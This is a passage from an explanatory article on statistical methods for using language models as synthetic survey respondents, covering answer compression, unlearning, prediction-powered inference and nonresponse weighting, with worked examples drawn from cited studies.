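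Ziaei's own fine-tuning improved accuracy but reduced the spread. Training on 100,000 World Values Survey answers raised the 70-billion-parameter model's share of exact matches from 49.7% to 57.9% but lowered its SD ratio from 0.64 to 0.50. The ratio was between 0.70 and 0.87 for the rich Western countries in the sample, but only 0.11 for Nigeria, which leaves about 1% of the variance. Always choosing the most common answer for each country and question would have been right 63.2% of the time, with no spread. The fine-tuned model had moved towards that rule.

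The training objective can explain much of this. Suppose 60% of the people with some persona answer yes and 40% answer no. Ordinary fine-tuning penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each real answer. If q is its probability of yes, the average penalty is

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

which is smallest at q = 0.6, the true share. Ziaei's 70-billion-parameter model instead learned by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows the model pairs of answers and rewards it for preferring the real one. Writing p for the share of pairs in which yes is the real answer, the ideal solution is

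new odds of yes = starting odds × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

where β sets how strongly the method holds the model to its starting point. With even starting odds and a β of 0.1, a common value, the new odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. A 60% majority has become 98%. Sampling at temperature 1 can't undo this, and in Ziaei's test it changed the SD ratio only from 0.50 to 0.51.

Reinforcement learning didn't solve the problem either. In a smaller model, a reward for accuracy changed almost nothing, and a reward designed around the answer distribution cut the SD ratio to 0.21. Mixing the fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model with an unaligned one raised the SD ratio from 0.51 to 0.62 on a separate set of answers, but the ratio for Nigeria was still only 0.36.

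Fine-tuning can therefore restore the total spread of answers to a question, but only if it rewards correct probabilities and the software then samples from them. The model couldn't have learned the answers to Ziaei's six test questions during fine-tuning, because they were not in that data. But the published results could have been in its earlier training data, since this wave of the survey came out in 2022.

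### Generating a whole questionnaire

Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, confirm that ordinary fine-tuning can get the shares for each question nearly right. But drawing each answer separately still loses the links between a person's answers. To keep those links, their method uses two fine-tuned models:

1. One model learns from single answers how often people with a given background choose each option. Averaging its probabilities over a population gives target shares for every question.
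2. Another model learns from complete questionnaires. It predicts each answer from the person's background and the answers so far, with the questions in random order, and then generates 16 candidate questionnaires per respondent.
3. The software weights whole questionnaires until the share of each answer matches the targets, then draws the final sample using those weights.

In an invented example with two yes/no questions, 50% of the candidates answer yes to both, 30% answer no to both, and 10% give each mixed combination. That makes 60% yes on each question, and the target is 50%. Weighting changes the shares to about 40% yes to both, 40% no to both, and 10% for each mixed combination. Both questions now match the target, and the correlation between them is still just under 0.6. Drawing the answers to each question separately would have put 25% in each group, with no correlation.

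Huang, Li and Shao tested the method on the 21 questions about personal values in the European Social Survey and on a survey of teachers. They measured errors in the shares for single questions and in the combinations of answers people give, both with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They also measured the error in Cronbach's α, which shows how closely answers to related questions rise and fall together. These are the results for a Qwen model on European countries that were not in the training data:

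| | Single questions | Combinations | Cronbach's α |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.084 | 0.175 | 0.625 |
| Fine-tuned, each question separate | 0.014 | 0.039 | 0.493 |
| Fine-tuned, questions in a fixed sequence | 0.045 | 0.049 | 0.089 |
| Two models combined | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.028 |

The combined method had the smallest errors in combinations and in α in all 12 tests, which covered two models, new countries and new questions. Its errors were larger on new questions. With only 1,000 people in the training data, its error in α was 0.066, compared with 0.406 for separate questions.

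The method restores the spread of answers to each question and the links between questions. Because each answer depends on the earlier ones, two respondents with the same background can also differ consistently across a questionnaire. But weighting can't produce a rare combination of opinions that none of the candidates holds. The method also needs complete questionnaires from real people, which a fully synthetic survey doesn't have.

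Testing the models on new countries and questions shows that they didn't just repeat their fine-tuning data. They may have seen published results before fine-tuning, but remembering the share of people who gave each answer to separate questions wouldn't be enough to produce the right combinations of answers.

In a small practical test, the researchers used synthetic answers to set a price and order stock, then used the answers of 97 real consumers to calculate the profit. Relying on the model without fine-tuning would have left about 880 unsold items per 1,000 potential customers. The combined method made the most profit, but its lead over the fixed sequence could easily be due to chance.

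### Making a model forget

A model's memory of its training data can also compress answers. If that data included a report that the typical American expected 3% inflation in 2020, the model may give that figure for every persona. Instructions to ignore information from after a given date don't reliably help. *Representative Agents in Disguise* (Rillo, 2025) found that models under strict date limits still sometimes mentioned events from after the cutoff, and reasoning models did so extensively.

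Dalloul and Pfeifer's *Can LLMs Mimic Household Surveys?* (2026) tries to remove what the model has memorized. One of the two researchers explains the work in Towards Data Science's *Can LLMs Replace Survey Respondents?* (2026). The pair had the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 answer the New York Federal Reserve's survey of consumer expectations. The model's median for 2020 was about right, but 95% of its answers fell within a two-point window, while people's answers ranged from about −25% to 27%.

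The researchers then made the model unlearn official inflation figures and the published averages of two household surveys. They tried two methods:

- **Gradient ascent** reverses normal training. It changes the model to make the unwanted text less predictable, while ordinary training on other examples protects its general abilities.
- **Negative preference optimisation** adapts DPO. As *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) explains, it treats the unwanted text as the rejected reply in a pair that has no preferred one.

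| | Answers equal to the most common one | Answers more than 3 points away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92% | 0% |
| Gradient ascent | 24% | 43% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 37% | 43% |
| People | | 44% |

Both methods nearly matched the share of people whose answers were far from the most common one. This supports the idea that recall caused much of the compression but doesn't prove it, because the examples used to protect the model's abilities came from individual survey data. The model may have learned some of the spread from those examples instead of recovering it by forgetting.

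A wide distribution of answers does not guarantee that they differ between demographic groups or respond to new information. In one experiment, people reported their expected inflation, read a piece of economic news and answered again. A replication gave the same task to a model playing 30,000 personas. After negative preference optimisation, the model's average answers hardly differed between demographic groups, and its revisions were the same whatever news it had received.

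Unlearning by gradient ascent restored much of the total spread, and the model then responded differently to different news. In the largest group of personas, 80% of the sample, information about monetary policy lowered expectations about as much as it had among people. But the model gave the highest expectations to personas with college degrees and high incomes, contrary to the human pattern.

Recall of training data also can't explain every failure to match a human distribution. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested models against an unpublished 2010 experiment on purchases of Korean instant noodles, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. The models reproduced the differences between experimental conditions reasonably well. But no model matched the distributions of how many packs people bought better than a baseline that used the same pooled distribution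 for every condition, even when the model's averages were accurate.

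## Calibrating on human answers

Three families of methods use a limited number of human answers to produce intervals that have roughly their stated coverage:

| Method | Human answers needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting the number of synthetic draws | Answers to past questions | The new question resembles the past ones |
| Prediction-powered inference | Some answers to the new question | The people who gave them are a random sample of the population |
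| Weighting for nonresponse | Some answers to the new question, and a record of everyone invited | The recorded facts account for who did not answer |

### Choosing the number of draws

Too many synthetic draws give false precision, but too few give an interval too wide to be useful. In the June 2026 version of their study, Huang and colleagues choose the number by testing it on questions that people have already answered:

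1. Collect past questions that resemble the new one, along with people's answers to them.
2. Have the model generate a large number of answers to each past question.
3. For each possible number of draws k, compute an interval for every past question from its first k synthetic answers. Record the share of questions whose interval misses the human average.
4. Choose the largest k for which this share is at most 2.5%, provided that every smaller number also passes.
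5. Draw k answers to the new question and compute the interval from them.

The limit on recorded misses is 2.5%, half the 5% that 95% coverage allows, because the human averages also come from samples. When a synthetic interval lies entirely above the true mean, the human average falls below the true mean about half the time, so the interval misses it too. Recorded misses are therefore at least about half as common as real ones.

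If the model's mean is even slightly wrong, an ordinary 95% interval has less than 95% coverage at every k. Huang and colleagues therefore also widen the interval by a factor of √C, with C set to 2.

Coverage is proven to fall short of the target by at most about √(2/m), where m is the number of past questions. With 231 past questions, this bound is about 9 percentage points, so a 95% interval is guaranteed only about 86% coverage.

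Coverage was better than that in practice. One test used 385 opinion questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, each with at least 400 human answers. The other used 412 multiple-choice maths questions from an online learning platform, each answered by at least 100 students. Huang and colleagues used three fifths of the questions to choose k and the rest to check the intervals, over 100 random splits. For all eight models, coverage was close to or above the target at each level tested (80%, 85%, 90% and 95%).

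### How many people a model is worth

Huang and colleagues interpret k/C as the number of people a model is worth. They compare the model to the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. Suppose a model contained a hidden pool of randomly chosen people, and each call returned one person's answer. Unlimited calls would reveal the pool's exact average but nothing more about the population, so the model would be worth as many interviews as there are people in the pool.

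For a yes/no question, the size is approximately

k/C ≈ 1.96² × s² / d²

where s is the standard deviation of the synthetic answers and d is the gap between the synthetic and human means. Both come from a question on which the model does badly, near the worst 5% of questions when ranked by d/s. If the model's standard deviation is halved and the gap stays the same, the model is worth a quarter as many people. Compression therefore lowers the number of draws, and the interval widens to allow for it.

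On the opinion questions, GPT-4o was worth about 58 people, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other five models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B) scored lower, so the newer GPT-5 mini did worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the maths questions, every model was worth about 20 people or fewer.

These sizes are useful for comparing models, but a size of 58 doesn't give a researcher the precision of 58 interviews. The theory determines the size only up to a constant factor, and the experiments used a very cautious interval that is valid for any sample size. At a size of 58, which corresponds to 116 draws, the interval formula adds a fixed margin of 0.36 on a scale from −1 to 1, before allowing for any variation in the answers. An ordinary interval from 58 people whose answers have a standard deviation of 0.5 has a total margin of only 0.13. On the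 maths questions, 40 draws give a fixed margin of 52 percentage points, so the interval excludes very little.

The method needs no human answers to the new question, so the choice of past questions is critical. The guarantee assumes that the new and past questions are drawn at random from the same pool. Long-running poll questions are a poor guide to a new controversy, because the model may have seen their published results. For example, the synthetic system that Morris, Leff and Enns tested did far worse on some newer or less prominent questions than on presidential approval. The coverage is also an average over questions, so even if 95% of intervals are right overall, the method can still fail almost every time on a few topics.

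### Adding a few human answers

A researcher who can interview even 10 or 30 people about the new question can combine their answers with synthetic ones. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference*, give each human answer a weight of 1 and each synthetic answer a weight of λ. With n human and k synthetic answers, the estimate is

(n × human mean + λk × synthetic mean) / (n + λk)

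For example, 100 synthetic answers with a weight of 0.3 count as much as 30 human answers. If 30 human answers average 3.0 and the synthetic answers average 3.4, the combined estimate is 3.2.

For each weight, the procedure finds the largest number of synthetic answers that keeps coverage at the target level for past questions. Plotting these numbers against the weights gives the size-weight frontier. To find the frontier, Huang and Wang take 500 human answers to each past question and treat the first n as the only ones available. They then build a reference interval from either all 500 answers or the remaining ones. A combined interval passes only if it contains the whole reference interval.

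The coverage guarantee holds for every combination on or below the frontier at once, so a researcher can choose the one with the shortest intervals afterwards without invalidating the guarantee.

Huang and Wang tested this on 235 questions from the World Values Survey, using GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini and up to 200 synthetic answers per question. Coverage stayed above the 90% target for every weight. The combined intervals were typically 42% to 53% narrower than intervals from human answers alone with 10 or 30 human answers, and 34% to 44% narrower with 50. These figures exclude the smallest weights, at which the frontier reached the limit of 200.

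The gains look less impressive because they are measured against human-only intervals that used the same cautious formula. With ten people, the formula gives a margin of more than 1.9 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the interval covers practically the whole scale. With 30 people and a standard deviation of 0.5, the margin is about 0.84, and halving it gives 0.42. The ordinary 90% interval from the same 30 people has a margin of 0.15, and its coverage at that sample size is usually close to 90%. The experiment therefore shows that synthetic answers can safely shorten a very cautious interval, but not that they improve on the interval most survey researchers would use.

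The guarantee again assumes that past and future questions come from the same pool, and it holds on average over questions. If the synthetic mean is badly wrong on the new question, adding synthetic answers moves the estimate away from the truth, and researchers can't detect this from the past questions.

### Correcting the synthetic average

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids this problem by measuring the model's error on the new question itself. The researcher needs a large set of profiles from the population and human answers from a small random sample of that population. The model answers for everyone in both groups. The estimate is the average synthetic answer in the large group plus the average difference between human and synthetic answers in the small one.

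Suppose the synthetic answers average 3.4 across 10,000 profiles. Among 100 people who also answered, the human answers average 3.0 and the synthetic answers for the same people average 3.5. The correction is −0.5, so the estimate is 2.9. If the model's answers had all been one point higher, the synthetic average would have been 4.4 and the correction −1.5, but the estimate would still be 2.9 because the correction cancels the model's average error, however large it is.

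*PPI++* (2023) adds a weight λ that controls how much the estimate relies on the model. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, write the estimate and its variance as

estimate = λ × (synthetic mean of the N profiles) + mean of (y − λŷ) among the n people

variance = λ² Var(ŷ)/N + Var(y − λŷ)/n

where y is a person's answer and ŷ is the synthetic answer for the same person. At λ = 0 the estimate is the ordinary human average, and at λ = 1 it is the one in the example.

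The best possible gain follows in three steps:

1. With unlimited synthetic answers, the first term of the variance disappears.
2. Let r be the correlation between a person's answer and the matching synthetic one. The remaining variance is smallest when λ is r times the human standard deviation divided by the synthetic one.
3. Putting that weight into the formula gives Var(y) × (1 − r²)/n, which is the variance of the human average multiplied by 1 − r².

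The correlation between Gemini's answers and those of the matched people in Suchecki and Florès's data averaged 0.28. Then 1 − r² is 0.92, and 100 people become worth about 108. The error bar shrinks by 4%. The table gives the same calculation for other correlations, with results rounded down:

| Predictions | Correlation r | What 100 people are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Digital twins with over 500 earlier answers | 0.20 | 104 |
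| Gemini with 31 attributes | 0.28 | 108 |
| Ordinary regression on the same 31 attributes | 0.44 | 124 |
| Invented example | 0.70 | 196 |
| Invented example | 0.90 | 526 |

The first figure comes from *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*. The regression needed thousands of human answers for training. Even a perfect model could predict a person's answers only as well as their profile allows. In Suchecki and Florès's data, the most flexible method explained about 21% of the variance in people's answers. A model that used the 31 attributes as well as that method did would make answers from 100 people as informative as answers from about 127.

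Adding more synthetic answers hardly helps. With 100 people and a correlation of 0.28, 100 extra profiles already provide about half of the possible gain, and 1,000 provide about nine tenths.

### Why compression matters less here

PPI still works if a model shrinks all its deviations from the mean by half, because the correlation with human answers stays the same and doubling λ restores the full gain. But if the model gives everyone the same answer, as GPT-5.4 practically did on some of the Singapore questions, there is no correlation to use, so the estimate is no more precise than the human average.

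Random variation in the synthetic answers makes PPI less efficient. Suppose a higher temperature doubles the variance of the answers by adding noise unrelated to the person. The correlation falls from 0.28 to 0.20, and 100 people give the precision that 104 would give without PPI, instead of 108. A researcher using PPI should therefore prefer a best guess for each profile, or an average of several draws. Imputation requires random variation in the synthetic answers, but with PPI the human answers supply that variation and the model only has to predict.

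The weight λ also matters. Gemini's SD ratio was about 0.93 and its correlation 0.28, so correcting its answers with λ = 1 would reduce the effective sample size of 100 people to about 74. The corrected average would still be unbiased, but it would have more variance than the human average alone. With λ = 1, the correction works best when the SD ratio equals the correlation r, which is the ratio you get by filling in profile means.

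*PPI++* proves that, in large samples, the best weight never makes the estimate less precise than the human average. But the researcher has to estimate the weight from the same human answers. *Regression for the Mean* (2024) shows that errors in the weight add variance when those answers are scarce, so the figures in the table are upper limits.

The standard version of PPI assumes that the people who answered represent everyone in the large set of profiles. If only enthusiastic customers answer, the correction measures the model's error for them and applies it to everyone.

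### How to spend a limited budget

*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies PPI to social science experiments. It treats human answers as the standard and synthetic answers as extra observations that may or may not be informative. The design can estimate averages and also causal effects, such as how much a message changes people's opinions. The paper defines a "PPI correlation", which measures how interchangeable predictions and human answers are, and derives the effective sample size from it. It also provides a power analysis for dividing a budget between costly human participants and cheap predictions.

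The variance formula shows this trade-off for a simple average. Suppose an interview costs $5, a synthetic answer costs one cent and the correlation is 0.28. The cheapest design uses between six and seven synthetic answers per person and costs about 5% less than interviews alone for the same precision. If synthetic answers were free, the saving would rise only to 8%.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses the variance formulas to calculate sample sizes. The earlier study of hostility between US parties needed about 300 people. With unlimited synthetic answers and a correlation of 0.28 between synthetic and human answers, it would need about 277.

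*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* applies a similar approach to randomised experiments, using model predictions as additional measurements alongside people's outcomes.

Measured gains have been small so far. In *Validating language models as study participants*, Jessica Hullman puts the largest increase in effective sample size at about 15%, even with far more synthetic answers than human ones. One reason is that people's behaviour in surveys and experiments is noisy, which limits how well any model can predict it. Gains can be larger when models label texts, because researchers usually write coding rules that reduce disagreement between human labellers.

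### Training the model or correcting it

Human answers can also go towards fine-tuning the model, which leaves fewer for correcting the estimate. Krsteski and colleagues compared these uses on three survey questions: how many calories Americans had eaten the day before, whether they live better than their parents did at the same age, and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. They tested three small open models and GPT-4o mini with four ways of producing synthetic answers. Each correction used 100 human answers:

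| How the model produced answers | Average error before correction | After correction with a tuned weight | Change in effective sample, full weight | Change in effective sample, tuned weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on earlier waves of the survey | 35% | 2.8% | −17% to −62% | +1% to +3% |
| Fine-tuned on other survey data | 86% | 3.5% | −14% to −73% | +1% to +2% |
| Demographic facts in the prompt | 56% | 4.3% | −22% to −51% | +3% to +6% |
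| Personas written from past answers | 51% | 5.4% | −20% to −61% | +1% to +14% |

The errors are percentages of the true average. Those left after correction come partly from the chance selection of the 100 people who answered, not only from the model's bias. The largest gain, 14%, was on the calorie question and corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, while a gain of 1% corresponds to about 0.1.

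The tuned weights averaged 0.15 on calories, 0.3 on living standards and 0.05 on the Supreme Court, so the corrected estimates relied mostly on the human answers. Reporting the average of the 100 people's answers alone would have produced much of the fall in error. The change in effective sample size is the fair test of the model's contribution, because it compares PPI with the human average.

Krsteski and colleagues then divided 1,000 human answers to the calorie question between fine-tuning and correction. Error was lowest when they used 20% for fine-tuning and 80% for correction. Using 80% for fine-tuning gave the largest average gain in efficiency, but more error and much more uncertainty. They recommend reserving most of the answers for correction, unless the researcher wants the best possible model for follow-up questions. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) concludes more broadly from this comparison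 that prompting, fine-tuning and correction complement one another.

The human answers used to fine-tune a model can't also be used to correct its estimates. A fine-tuned model fits the people it was trained on unusually well, so a correction based on their answers would underestimate its error for everyone else.

A correction for the whole population can also make the estimate for a subgroup less accurate. Krsteski and colleagues shifted the fine-tuned model's answers to match the corrected overall average on the calorie question. The error fell in six of the seven groups they report (from 13.9% to 8.7% for men, for example) but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. A single shift can't fit groups with different errors, so a researcher who needs an estimate for women has to calculate the correction from women's answers, which leaves fewer people to base it on.

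### When some people don't answer

Even a well-drawn sample stops being representative if certain kinds of people don't respond. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, address this with augmented inverse probability weighting, an established method from missing-data research. In their version, a response model estimates each invited person's chance of answering, and an outcome model predicts each person's answer partly from the language model's prediction.

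The calculation starts with the predicted answer for every invited person. For each person who answered, it then adds the difference between the actual and predicted answers, divided by that person's chance of answering. If that chance is 40%, the difference is multiplied by 2.5.

In the earlier survey of 500 young and 500 old people, 200 of the young and 400 of the old answered, and 70% of the young and 40% of the old supported the policy. Suppose the outcome model predicts 60% support among the young and the correct 40% among the old. It then predicts 300 young supporters and 200 old ones. But the 200 young people who answered include 140 supporters, 20 more than predicted. Each young respondent represents 2.5 young people, so the correction adds 50 supporters. The total is 550 out of 1,000, which gives the correct estimate of 55%.

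In large samples, the estimate is right if either of the two models is right. The interval depends more heavily on both. Tigre and Souto simulated four situations in which the recorded facts accounted for nonresponse, and a fifth in which nonresponse depended on the missing answer:

| Situation | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|
| Both models right | About 95% |
| Only the response model right | Over 99% |
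| Only the outcome model right | 88% to 94% |
| Neither model right | 0.1% to 81% |
| Nonresponse depends on the missing answer | 0% to 0.2% |

In the last situation, the estimate was off by about the same amount whether or not the models were right. The method therefore needs what Holtdirk and colleagues call ignorable missingness, which rules out answers that are missing not at random.

Tigre and Souto found the same contrast when they paired real people's answers with synthetic ones and hid some of the human answers. When the hiding depended only on recorded facts, coverage was 95% to 97%. When it depended on the answers themselves, coverage fell to 0% to 4%, and average ratings of the US parties were off by more than 5 points on a 100-point scale.

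The method also needs a complete list of everyone invited, with background facts and a synthetic answer for each person. Everyone on the list must have some chance of responding. Tigre and Souto withhold the estimate if anyone's estimated chance is below 0.1%, which happened in 99 of 12,000 attempts. A company that buys a ready-made panel of 200 people usually can't apply the method, because it doesn't know who declined.

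Tigre and Souto also explain why their earlier correction had seemed to work. The term meant to correct the language model's errors cancelled out of the formula exactly. The results still looked good because the estimate was mostly the average of the human answers, which was far more accurate than the uncorrected synthetic average. They retracted those results as evidence for the method.

### Better intervals, unchanged answers

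All of these methods correct an estimate or its interval but leave the synthetic answers unchanged. Krsteski and colleagues acknowledge that the responses themselves remain biased after the correction. A synthetic sample that had too few answers at the ends of the scale will still have too few.

A researcher can estimate a minority's size by applying PPI to the share of people who choose an option. Suppose 8 of 100 people choose an option that no synthetic respondent chooses. Every synthetic prediction for that option is zero, so PPI returns the human share of 8%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 13%. The interval is valid, but it is no narrower than the one from the human answers alone. If the researcher uses the same synthetic respondents to simulate a vote, the option will still get no votes.
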